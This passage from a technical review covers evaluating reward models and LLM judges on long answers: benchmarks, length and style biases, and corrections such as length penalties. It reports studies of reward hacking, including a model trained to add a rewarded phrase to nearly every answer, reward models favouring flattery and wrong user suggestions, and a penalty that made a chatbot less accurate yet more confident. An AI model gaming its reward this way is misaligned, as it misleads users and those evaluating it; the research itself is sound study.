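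The scalar models gain only about two points. By the formula, roughly 4% of the English comparisons were ties (0.96 × 56.7% = 54.4%), too few to explain a gap of more than 25 points between these models and people. GPT-4o gains more because it could declare a tie and sometimes did so wrongly. Even the LLM judge that was best at recognizing ties identified only 9% of the English ones.

Among the English pairs with a winner, the longer answer won 43% of the time. Always choosing the shorter answer would have been right about 57% of the time, as often as the scalar reward models. Longer answers may have lost partly because the marking procedure gives no credit for extra material. A preference for length would make a reward model less accurate here, even though it looks like good judgement on Xu and colleagues' pairs.

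The models also disagreed with each other. Fan and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. In English, kappa between Skywork-Reward-Llama and each of five other models ranged from −0.06 to 0.09. A researcher who replaced Skywork-Reward-Llama with one of the other five could expect a different verdict on roughly half of the pairs.

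### When LLM judges supply the labels

Some benchmarks use language models instead of experts to decide which answer is better. *Long-form RewardBench* covers question answering, answers based on retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematics, with between 227 and 458 items in each area. Outside mathematics, its developers built each item as follows:

1. GPT-4o wrote marking criteria for the question and gave each a weight.
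2. GPT-4o scored a range of answers against the criteria.
3. The developers picked one answer at random as the winner, and three answers with lower scores as the losers.
4. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the winner with each loser, and the developers kept the item only if the winner beat all three.

A reward model passes an item if it scores the winner above all three losers, so guessing would pass 25% of items. Each mathematics item pairs a correct solution with an incorrect one, so guessing would pass 50%.

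Scalar models took most of the top places. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B, a scalar model with only 3 billion parameters, scored highest at 74.9%, narrowly ahead of GPT-4.1 at 74.6% and Claude Opus 4 at 74.4%. The gap was wider in mathematics, where Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 90% while most scalar models stayed near 70%. The developers attribute this to written reasoning. Question answering was the hardest area, and nearly every model listed scored between 46% and 61%. Two Skywork models are listed at 86% and 88%, but their figures for question answering and retrieved documents look swapped.

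The judging method also affects the pass rate. GPT-4o passed 61% of the items when it chose the best answer, but 41% when it graded each answer separately. It often gave the best answer and a worse one the same grade, which counts as a failure.

Except in mathematics and a separate test with planted errors, these results show how often a model agrees with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may differ from how often it agrees with people. GPT-4o helped create the labels, but when it had to choose the best of four answers to a question, it picked the labelled winner only 46.5% of the time. The labels therefore depend on the marking procedure as well as on the answers.

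The winning answers in question answering were also 44% longer on average than the losing ones. The developers argue that detail is a merit in long answers, which is often true, but the experts in *LFQA-E* more often preferred the shorter answer. A reward model that scores longer answers higher could therefore do well on one benchmark and badly on the other, even if it judges content equally well on both.

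The developers also trained reward models on 30,000 pairs that they had labelled in the same way and sorted into four groups by length. Scalar models were about equally accurate on long answers whichever group they had trained on, but generative models did better after training on longer answers. The scalar result is encouraging for a team whose existing comparisons are mostly of short answers, though the doubts about the labels apply to this test too.

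The two types of model rank in the opposite order on a newer benchmark, *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). It tests them on research reports, most of them 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long, that AI systems wrote after searching the web. LLM judges scored the reports against detailed criteria for each task. Doctorate holders and doctoral students then removed the cases where they completely disagreed with the result. The reports in each group were within 10% of each other in length.

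On the 160 pairs, every LLM judge except one small, older model scored between 75% and 92%, while all but one of the scalar models scored between 59% and 68%. GPT-4.1 scored 92%. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2, a scalar model that had almost tied with it on *Long-form RewardBench*, scored 66%. Liu and colleagues point out that the scalar models had not been trained on research reports. Matching the lengths may also have removed a signal these models rely on.

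The LLM judges may also have had an advantage, because other LLM judges produced the original labels and may favor the same kinds of answers. The ranking of the LLM judges also changed with the task. When they had to pick the best of three reports, GPT-4.1 fell to 60% and Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 82% to 91%. These results are good evidence that scalar models perform poorly on research reports, but they don't reliably show which LLM judge to use.

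### Votes by chatbot users

The largest body of human comparisons comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), that includes 16,038 of these votes, cast by 6,120 people on answers from 20 chatbots. The questions range from programming to casual conversation, so not every answer is long. Excluding ties, scalar reward models matched between 57% and 67% of votes, and single LLM judges matched between 63% and 68%. Always choosing the longer answer matched 60%.

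More recent figures suggest that a well-trained reward model can do better. *DualEval* (2026) compares a public reward model with a proprietary one owned by *DualEval*'s developers, using pairs with human votes. On 376 general questions, the public model matched 60% of votes and the proprietary one 74%. On 120 mathematics questions, the figures were 71% and 88%. Outsiders can't examine the proprietary model, but the size of the gap suggests that results from public reward models may not hold for all reward models.

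The table brings together the results for choices between two answers, without ties:

| Comparisons | Who decided which answer was better | Reward models | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, Reddit questions | Experts | 67% (scalar) | 66–74% |
| Fan and colleagues, English | Experts using a reference answer | 57–58% (scalar), 68% (generative) | 60–67% |
| Frick and colleagues, all questions | Chatbot users | 57–67% (scalar) | 63–68% |
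| *DualEval*, general questions | Chatbot users | 60% (public), 74% (proprietary) | Not tested |
| Liu and colleagues, research reports | LLM judges, with a human check | Mostly 59–68% (scalar) | Mostly 75–92% |

Every figure above 75% in the table is based on labels from LLM judges. Most figures based on human labels are between 57% and 74%.

The models in these tests are one or more generations behind the current ones. The PPE results cover judges and chatbots from 2024. The newest judges in *LFQA-E*, *Long-form RewardBench* and *DeepResearch RewardBench* date from 2025, even though *DeepResearch RewardBench* appeared in November 2026. Today's LLM judges are probably more accurate on the same pairs. But today's chatbots also write better answers, and differences between good answers may be harder to judge.

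### From single votes to whole systems

Someone who wants to know which of several chatbots is best needs a correct overall ranking, even if some verdicts on individual questions are wrong. Frick and colleagues therefore also used each reward model to rank the 20 chatbots, and compared each ranking with the one from human votes. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

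Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B matched only 56.6% of individual votes, the lowest of any model tested, yet its ranking of the chatbots correlated at 0.95 with the human ranking. Choosing the longer answer matched more of the votes, 59.8%, but produced a ranking that correlated at 0.34.

Averaging makes this possible. Suppose people prefer system X to system Y on 60% of questions. A reward model agrees with 57% of their votes, and its mistakes have nothing to do with which system wrote the answer. It will prefer X on

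0.60 × 0.57 + 0.40 × 0.43 = 51.4%

of questions. The first term covers the questions where people chose X and the model agreed, and the second covers those where people chose Y and the model disagreed. X's lead shrinks from 20 percentage points to less than three, but X is still ahead. Each chatbot in PPE took part in about 1,600 comparisons on average, enough for many small leads to show. On 40 questions, luck could easily reverse a lead that small.

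Human disagreement also lowers accuracy on single votes without harming the ranking. If people prefer chatbot X to chatbot Y on 60% of questions, a judge who knows X is generally better and always votes for it without reading the answers will match only 60% of votes but still rank the two correctly. A reward model might behave a little like this if it recognizes the general style of a stronger chatbot. It would then be useful for ranking chatbots, but not for deciding which of two answers from the same chatbot is better.

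Averaging does not help when the mistakes favor one system, as length bias does if one system is wordier. The length rule in PPE failed for this reason, since it scored the wordiest chatbots higher on question after question.

When Frick and colleagues looked only at comparisons in which people had preferred the shorter answer, the correlation for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B fell from 0.95 to 0.58. Athene-RM-70B, the most accurate scalar model on individual votes, fell from 0.93 to 0.44. The length rule's correlation was −0.99, an almost perfect reversal. This test is harsher than ordinary use because it leaves out every comparison in which people preferred the longer answer. But it shows that good rankings on the full set depended partly on length helping to predict which answer people preferred.

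A correlation of 0.95 on 20 well-known chatbots may not carry over to a new comparison. Two versions of the same system may be much closer in quality than the chatbots in PPE were, and they may differ in a way that skews the reward model's scores.

### Which measures predict the quality of trained models

Reward models also help to train chatbots, and a developer would like to know in advance which one will produce the best result. Frick and colleagues tested this directly with nine reward models:

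1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot, wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts.
2. Each reward model scored the answers. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one, and a randomly chosen position in the ranking supplied the rejected one.
3. The researchers trained a copy of the chatbot on each reward model's pairs, using direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones.
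4. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes between the resulting chatbots and a few untrained ones for comparison.

A reward model's accuracy on individual human votes was the best predictor of how well the chatbot trained with it did, with an overall correlation of 0.77. How well the reward model ranked the 20 chatbots had almost no predictive value. Athene-RM-70B produced the best of the nine trained chatbots, which had an Arena score of 1,216 against 1,178 for the original chatbot. That difference is equivalent to winning about 55% of votes between the two. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B was excellent at ranking chatbots, but the chatbot trained with it scored 1,173, no better than the original.

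The training method helps explain this. All 16 answers came from the same chatbot, so a reward model had to distinguish between answers of similar style and quality, rather than between stronger and weaker systems. Accuracy on individual votes comes closer to measuring that ability. Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's results in its weakest categories predicted the outcome better than its average did, perhaps because training can exploit a weakness in any one area. The exact correlations are uncertain because the study covered only nine reward models and one small chatbot.

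The most widely used benchmark, *RewardBench* by Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, tests reward models on chat, safety and reasoning. Frick and colleagues trained chatbots using nine popular or high-scoring reward models, and the reward models with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse chatbots. By then, the benchmark had become too easy to distinguish the best reward models from one another.

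*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, most of them new questions from real users. In most of its areas, a reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four. The areas include factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and following precise instructions, and the good answer is mostly one that meets an objective standard, not one that people preferred. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. The updated version of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gets 94% on RewardBench and 75% on RewardBench 2, but only 58% on the English pairs in *LFQA-E* that had a winner. A high score on a general benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how well a reward model judges long explanations.

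Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly with results in best-of-n selection. The scores were less useful for reinforcement learning, because the best reward model depended on the chatbot being trained. Results could get much worse if the reward model and the chatbot were not built from the same base model. In VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*, Lambert, who worked on both benchmarks, recommended choosing reward models by benchmark score for best-of-n selection and data filtering, but not for reinforcement learning.

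*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason why accuracy is not enough for reinforcement learning. Suppose one reward model scores the jellyfish answers at 2.1 for B and 0.9 for A, and another, using the same overall scale, scores them at 1.51 and 1.50. Both score B higher, so their accuracy on this pair is the same. But reinforcement learning strengthens answers according to how far their scores stand out from those of other answers, and the second model's scores provide almost no training signal.

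Their measure of this is reward variance, the spread of the scores that a reward model gives to answers the chatbot is likely to produce. For a question q and an answer y, it is

Var[s(q, y)] = average of (s(q, y) − mean score for q)²

The variance of a reward model's scores equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled answers. Razin and colleagues proved that when this variance is low, quality can rise only slowly, however accurate the reward model is. Their lower limit on the training time needed for a given improvement is proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the limit.

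They tested the idea by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models. Human votes would have cost too much, so they used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the measure of true quality. One of the reward models ranked every pair correctly by this standard, but the researchers had made the differences between its scores small. It improved the language model more slowly than other reward models that correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers.

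After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in simulated quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers. The negative correlation may not hold in general, because the comparison involved only about half a dozen reward models, including the artificial case. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. Accuracy also mattered more in longer training, where an inaccurate reward model can eventually make answers worse.

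These findings are compatible with Frick and colleagues' result that accuracy was the best predictor. Their DPO experiment used reward models only to rank answers, so the size of the gaps between scores made no difference. The gaps also make no difference when a developer filters by keeping the top-scoring answer to each prompt, or in best-of-n selection, for which Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

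## What raises a score without making the answer better

A reward model has to infer why people preferred an answer, so training gives weight to any trait that preferred answers tend to share, such as length or a confident tone, even if nobody chose an answer because of it. Adding that trait to any answer then raises its score.

### From companion to cause

Suppose annotators always choose the correct answer of two. In 80% of pairs only the correct answer opens with "Yes, you are right", and in the other 20% only the wrong one does. A reward model that can't tell which answer is correct can still predict most choices from the phrase. Its loss is lowest when the phrase adds

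ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39

points to the score. In the earlier example, Answer B about jellyfish scored 2.1 and Answer A scored 0.9. With the phrase in front of it, Answer A would score 2.29 and win.

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts in which a user asks a question, suggests the right answer and admits to being unsure. They put a fixed phrase in front of the preferred answer 80% of the time and in front of the rejected answer otherwise. They trained a reward model on this data and used it to train a language model by reinforcement learning. On 92.67% of test prompts, all 50 sampled answers contained the phrase. The language model used it almost every time partly because it raised the score on every question. The model had also imitated the preferred answers in an earlier training stage, which contributed to the effect.

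Wang and colleagues point out that more comparisons would not remove this kind of error. If the new pairs have the same bias, they only make the 1.39-point estimate more precise. The researchers instead added a training penalty for scoring answers with the phrase differently from answers without it. Applying the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers reduced the 92.67% to 19.78%, while applying it to all answers at once reduced it only to 62.64%. The second drop was probably smaller because answers with the phrase really were better on average, so making the two groups score alike also worked against the preference for correct answers.

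### Changing one trait at a time

Ordinary answers differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell what a reward model is responding to. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made pairs that differ mainly in one trait:

1. GPT-4o answered a question.
2. It rewrote the answer to add the trait, for example by making it longer and changing nothing else.
3. It rewrote that version to take the trait out again.
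4. The researchers compared the two rewrites, so that any oddities of machine rewriting would appear in both.

The researchers did this for length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattery. A vague version of Answer B might say that jellyfish "rely on several biological systems that work together to help them respond to their surroundings". Each trait had 100 pairs of answers, and three people judged each pair. The questions used to test flattery contained an opinion, such as that modern art is just lazy. The questions used to test vagueness were about language-processing research and required expert knowledge, so three of the researchers judged those pairs themselves.

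Four scalar reward models, all trained on the same public collection of comparisons, scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs on average, while people preferred it in 33.7%. The models scored the version with jargon higher in 47.5% of pairs, and people preferred it in 20.9%. The models scored the vague version higher about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of those pairs. They scored the version with lists higher 89.5% of the time, but people chose it about as often, and the models and people disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs.

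The effect of flattery was less clear. People chose the flattering version about half the time and the reward models chose it slightly less often, but the models' choices differed from the human majority's on 40.6% of individual pairs. Three LLM judges chose the flattering version 75% to 85% of the time.

For two of the traits, length and flattery, the human majority on any one pair is unreliable. Bharadwaj and colleagues counted a unanimous verdict as full agreement and a two-to-one verdict as two thirds. Three people tossing coins would average 75% on this measure. The annotators averaged 71.9% on length and 74.1% on flattery, although votes for a tie may have lowered these figures a little. A reward model that disagrees with the majority on one of these pairs is therefore not clearly wrong. The overall preference for shorter answers is more reliable. The shorter version won 59 of the 89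 pairs that had a majority, and coin tossing would rarely produce a split that uneven.

The reward models' training data help explain the gaps. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from those data, an answer with a list beat one without 65.5% of the time, and an answer with jargon beat one without 54.4% of the time. In ordinary answers, technical terms may signal that the writer knows the subject. In the rewritten pairs, the terms reflected no extra knowledge and people disliked them, but the reward models still showed almost no preference between the two versions.

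### Agreement, hedging and familiar style

Newer reward models are better in some respects, but Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that several biases persist. They tested four recent models at or near the top of public rankings and an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model from before the chatbot era. To test for bias toward agreeing with the user, they kept only questions on which the reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user made no suggestion. They then added a suggestion to each question and checked whether the answer that agreed with it scored highest.

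| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

Ideally, a reward model would never favor a user's wrong suggestion and always favor a correct one. DeBERTa's choices hardly depended on whether the user was right. AllenAI-Llama-8B almost never rejected a correct suggestion, but it also switched away from an answer it had scored correctly on more than half of the questions where the user was wrong. A system that corrects a mistaken user could therefore score lower than one that agrees.

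All five models also penalized expressions of doubt. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of correct answers, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, the models scored the one without the hedge higher, although a wrong answer does less harm if it is hedged. A careful long answer may need several hedges, wherever the evidence is mixed.

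Scores can also be biased for or against the writing style of a particular language model. The researchers measured how typical each answer was of one language model's writing compared with that of nine others, and correlated this with the scores. The correlations were weak on average, at about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction for individual language models. If one of two systems being compared gets higher scores for its style, averaging the scores across answers doesn't remove that advantage.

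Most of these tests used short answers to questions with a known solution, so the exact rates may differ for long explanations. The exception is the style test, which used ordinary chatbot conversations.

### Errors near the beginning of a long answer

The score can also depend on where a mistake occurs. *Long-form RewardBench* tested this with 100 prompts from outside mathematics, which Gemini 2.5 answered at eight lengths from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The study inserted a false statement that fitted the surrounding text into one copy of an answer, and a similar but true statement at the same place in another copy. A second version of the test used harmful and harmless phrases instead. The number of insertions scaled with the length of the answer. This produced 7,200 pairs, in which the copy without the error should always score higher.

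A scalar reward model from the Skywork series performed about equally well on short and long answers, but it caught errors near the end more often than earlier ones. GPT-4o, used as a judge, became less accurate as answers grew longer and was worst at catching errors in the middle.

The developers suggest that the scalar model learned to focus on later text because the two texts in a training pair begin with the same question and differ only after it. The design of scalar models may also contribute. In the five models that Fein and colleagues studied, the output head calculates the score from the model's internal state at the last token, so an early error can affect the score only if that state still reflects it.

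An early error can be worse for a reader than a late one, because the rest of the explanation may build on it. The planted-error test covered only two models, both from 2024. Its shortest answers were several times as long as a typical ELI5 answer, so it is better evidence about reports than about explanations of a paragraph or two.

### When a longer answer deserves a higher score

Length biases a reward model only to the extent that it affects the score more than it affects people's judgments when the rest of the answer stays the same. By the same standard, the reward models' much higher scores for answers with lists were hardly a bias, because people also strongly preferred lists.

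The rewriting test measured the effect of padding, since GPT-4o had instructions to change only the length. People disliked the padding, but long answers are usually long because they make more points, and people may well like those. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, acknowledge this problem with their own correction, which treats any correlation between length and score as a fault. Fein and colleagues accept that scores may vary with length, and aim only to stop wordiness from making a correct answer lose to a wrong one.

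People's preferences can also need correcting. If annotators enjoy flattery, a reward model that scores flattery highly reflects their preferences accurately, but few evaluators would want to rank systems by those scores. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary reward models on preference labels with a deliberate gender bias, and the models largely reproduced it.

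As an alternative, Gaebler and colleagues compute a score by adding up separate ratings on a long list of criteria drawn from the published principles for Anthropic's Claude models. Each criterion has a visible weight, which they first estimate from a language model's rankings of answers. The estimated weights rewarded sycophancy. They changed this reward to a penalty, and the language models they then trained became much less sensitive to users' stated opinions. An ordinary scalar reward model has no such weight to inspect, so developers usually correct it through its training data or by adjusting its scores.

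### Balancing the training pairs

The most direct way to correct for length is to balance the comparisons so that length alone no longer predicts the winner. In Zhao and colleagues' test data, the preferred answer was the longer one in 58% of pairs. To balance 1,000 such pairs, a developer would keep the 420 in which the shorter answer won and a random 420 of the 580 in which the longer one won. This discards 160 comparisons. The loss grows quickly as the preference for longer answers gets stronger, and it matters more when data are scarce.

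Balancing can also overcorrect. It removes the right number of comparisons if people chose longer answers only because they were longer. But suppose people cared only about completeness, and would split evenly between two equally complete answers of different lengths. The developer has kept all the comparisons that the longer answer lost, but only 72% of those it won (420 of 580). In the balanced data, the longer of two equally complete answers therefore wins only 42% of the time. The reward model would learn to deduct ln(58/42), or 0.32 points, for being longer, although no annotator penalized length.

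Recent reward models show something like this overcorrection. Fein and colleagues compared a wrong solution to school mathematics problems with two correct ones, a concise version of about 170 words and a wordy version of about 480. The older DeBERTa model could not tell the concise correct solution from the wrong one, but it usually preferred the wordy correct solution, as a model with ordinary length bias would. Several of the recent models instead chose the correct solution less often when it was wordy, so they preferred some wrong answers because they were short. The developers of these models had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers.

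Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs instead of removing them. They started with pairs in which neither answer had a given trait, used GPT-4o to rewrite the rejected answer to include it, and trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these new pairs per trait. The models' disagreement with people fell by 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon. For length it fell by 3.4 points, within the margin of error.

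In the new pairs, the trait appears only in rejected answers. This helps with jargon, which the models had scored too highly. They hadn't scored lists or flattery too highly, and for those traits their disagreement with people rose by about four or five points, although these increases are also within the margin of error.

### Length penalties and fitted curves

A length penalty leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output:

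adjusted score = score − λ × (length / 100)

The developer chooses λ, the number of points to deduct per 100 words or tokens. With λ = 1 and length in words, Answer B falls from 2.1 to 1.25 and Answer A from 0.9 to −0.2. A fuller version of Answer B that also explains how jellyfish find food might have 170 words and a score of 2.7. Its adjusted score would be 1.0, lower than the original Answer B's, because the penalty deducts 0.85 points for the additional 85 words whether they are useful or padding.

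A fixed penalty also assumes that every additional word earns the same undeserved bonus. Zhao and colleagues fitted a curve instead:

1. They trained an ordinary reward model and left its length bias in place.
2. They trained a small network that receives only the length of an answer, and adjusted it until its output correlated as strongly as possible with the reward model's score.
3. They continued to train the reward model on human comparisons, with an additional penalty for any correlation between its scores and the network's output.
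4. They switched between the two models every eight training steps, so that the curve kept up as the bias changed.

The fitted curve for the length bonus rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases declined slightly. A typical ELI5 answer is longer than that. If other reward models have a similar curve, a fixed penalty would keep deducting points well past the length where the bonus stops growing. But Zhao and colleagues trained on general chatbot conversations, and a reward model trained on long answers may have a different curve.

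To see what each correction did, they split their test pairs by whether people had preferred the longer or the shorter answer. These are the results for reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B, together with a method called ODIN, which trains separate outputs for length and quality and keeps only the second:

| Method | All pairs | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
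| Length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% |
| ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% |
| Fitted curve | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |

None of the corrections changed overall accuracy much, as the first column shows. But the fitted curve made the reward model better at recognizing good short answers and worse at recognizing good long ones, a change that isn't visible in overall accuracy.

The fitted curve did help in best-of-8 selection. With GPT-4 as the judge and an adjustment for its length bias, the selected answers beat those of the unselected system 72.6% of the time, compared with 68.3% without the curve. They were also shorter, at 125 tokens instead of 148, though both lengths are short for long-form answers.

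Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal states over wordy correct answers and over concise ones, and took the difference as the direction that represents length. They then removed that component before the output head calculated the score. This reduced length bias in both the older model and the overcorrected ones, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The technique also worked for hedging, but it failed for agreement with the user because it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other harm.

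### What happened after a length penalty

Each of these corrections targets a specific trait. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show that a system trained on the corrected score can change in other ways instead. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot, against a recent Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in an answer. They repeated each setting four times.

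| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

The penalty made answers shorter, as intended. But the chatbot also got many more open questions wrong while stating higher confidence, and that confidence became a poorer guide to whether an answer was right. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only that would have missed these problems. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty is the likely cause.

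Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. It happens partly because reward models already score hedges low, and hedges also add length. Once length is penalized, leaving out "I'm not entirely sure" raises the score in two ways. This explains the rise in confidence better than the loss of accuracy. The experiment doesn't establish exactly why accuracy fell.

The penalty was so severe that 100 additional tokens could cancel almost any advantage in quality, since a lead of eight points on the Bradley–Terry scale means a 99.97% chance of being preferred. A milder penalty might do less harm. The experiment also used one small chatbot, one reward model and short factual questions, so it shows that substitution can happen but not how often it happens with long answers.

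Some evidence suggests that other traits could shift in the same way. Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 replies from eight language models to people who described a personal conflict and whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. Replies that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not. A length penalty could therefore favor flattery as well as confidence, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

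### Why a fixed set of answers misses the shift

Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of answers, such as those in RewardBench, to confirm that scores no longer correlate with length and that accuracy hasn't dropped. But a system that trains on the corrected score, or uses it to select outputs, produces different answers, which this check doesn't cover.

A simplified version of Lamparth and colleagues' proof makes the problem concrete. Suppose an answer has three traits, length, confidence and quality, and its score is their sum. People care only about quality. In the fixed test set the three traits are unrelated, so the correction subtracts length and leaves confidence plus quality. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely, while a restraint of strength β keeps the system close to its starting point. If the traits follow a normal distribution with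 equal spread, training moves the average of each trait by its covariance with the score, divided by β. Compared with training on the uncorrected score, the correction therefore has these effects:

change in confidence = −r(length, confidence) / β

change in quality = −r(length, quality) / β

Here r is the correlation between two traits among the answers that the system writes before training. It says nothing about the test set. The same reward model with the same correction, and so with identical test results, can have four different outcomes:

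| r(length, confidence) | r(length, quality) | Confidence | Quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | Unchanged | Rises | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | Falls | Rises | Improvement with a side effect |
| 0.5 | Slightly above 0 | Falls | Falls | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | Unchanged | Falls | Overcorrection |

If a system's longer answers tend to be more accurate and less confident, the formulas predict that the correction will make its answers less accurate and more confident, as happened with the small Llama chatbot. A larger test set wouldn't help, nor would knowing the true quality of every answer in it, because the outcome depends on answers outside the test set.

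Tests on fixed answers can also mislead when they pool questions. Lamparth and colleagues retested Huang and colleagues' curve-fitting method, which estimates the typical score at each length and subtracts it. Across all questions, the average strength of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.32 to 0.04. This pooled figure is misleading because each question's scores include their own arbitrary constant, and best-of-n selection only compares answers to the same question. Within single questions, all four recent reward models scored longer answers lower after the correction, and in three of them this new bias was stronger than the original. On mathematics problems, one reward model's best-of-n accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

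### Testing a correction on new answers

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on the answers it leads to:

1. Use the reward model with and without the correction, either in best-of-n selection or in a short run of reinforcement learning.
2. Compare the true quality of the resulting answers, using a measure that doesn't share the reward model's standards.
3. Measure traits that the correction did not target. With a length correction these should include at least confidence and sycophancy.
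4. Report how much the correction changed the spread of the scores, which also affects reinforcement learning.
5. Repeat the test with at least two starting systems from different model families, because the outcome depends on how each one writes.

Best-of-n selection keeps the cost down, but the second step is hard for long-form answers because it requires new human comparisons. The test also can't rule out a shift in an unmeasured trait.

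Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward models, and none reported enough to establish that a correction had worked without side effects. In five of them, true quality fell in at least one setting, in either the original results or a re-test. Another 12 found that the resulting system's answers improved, but did not report a wide enough range of untargeted traits to rule out side effects. The remaining 13 did not measure the quality of those answers. None of the 30 checked whether the resulting system had become more confident.

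## Reward models trained on few comparisons

Correcting a reward model for length bias is only worthwhile if the model has learned something besides length, and a model trained on a few hundred comparisons may not have. Many different scoring rules fit a small training set, and a small test set often can't show which one the model has learned.

### Many rules fit 200 pairs

Suppose specialists have judged 200 pairs of answers, and the longer answer won 130 of them, or 65%. The simplest rule gives the longer answer a fixed bonus. The best-fitting bonus is ln(130/70), or 0.62 points, which lowers the average loss from 0.693 (pure guessing) to 0.647.

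Suppose the specialists actually value completeness, and the more complete answer won 150 of the pairs. A rule based on completeness would fit better, with a loss of 0.562. But a model can measure length directly from the text, whereas judging completeness requires knowledge of what a full answer would contain. Training has to identify which of the model's internal features track completeness from only 200 examples.

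The output head of a modern reward model may have several thousand weights. When there are more weights than comparisons, some setting of the weights will almost always match the specialists' choice on every training pair, even if they chose by tossing a coin. Infinitely many settings do so, and they can rank the next pair differently. Which one training arrives at depends on the starting model and the training procedure.

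Reward models tend to learn simple features, such as length, first. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on up to 15 million pairs of forum answers. Very early in training, accuracy was 82% on pairs where voters preferred the longer answer and 57% where they preferred the shorter one. Always choosing the longer answer would have scored 100% and 0%, so the model had already learned other features. But accuracy on the second group then rose only with the logarithm of the number of pairs, so the model needed a lot of data to learn when a shorter answer is better. Smaller reward models may rely more on simple features. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports this pattern in models trained on comparisons without a separate reward model.

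Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, trained DeBERTa reward models on small parts of four datasets. They also measured how often the longer answer in a comparison was the preferred one.

| Dataset | Judges | Training pairs | Reward model | Choosing the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Mostly graduate students | 989 | 71.2% | 70.0% |
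| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 968 | 58.1% | 57.0% |
| UltraFeedback, recalculated | GPT-4 | 2,863 | 69.0% | 67.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 1,448 | 53.1% | 52.4% |

The reward models were less than two points ahead in every row. The comparison is rough because the two columns come from different pairs and the reward models' results are F1 scores, which only approximate accuracy here. It doesn't prove that the models had learned only length. More data helped. Training on 14,472 pairs raised the HH-RLHF result to 59.5%, and training on 4,828 raised the first UltraFeedback result to 64.3%.

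Hauptvogel and colleagues also tried to enlarge small datasets by labelling more pairs automatically, using simple rules based on features such as length, readability and variety of words. On MT-Bench, 16,522 extra pairs raised the result from 71.2% to 78.2%. On HH-RLHF, the extra pairs didn't help once there were about 7,000 original ones. The most accurate rule on MT-Bench favored longer answers, so a specialist team using this method could improve its reward model's test result while also strengthening the model's length bias.

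### What 60 held-out pairs can show

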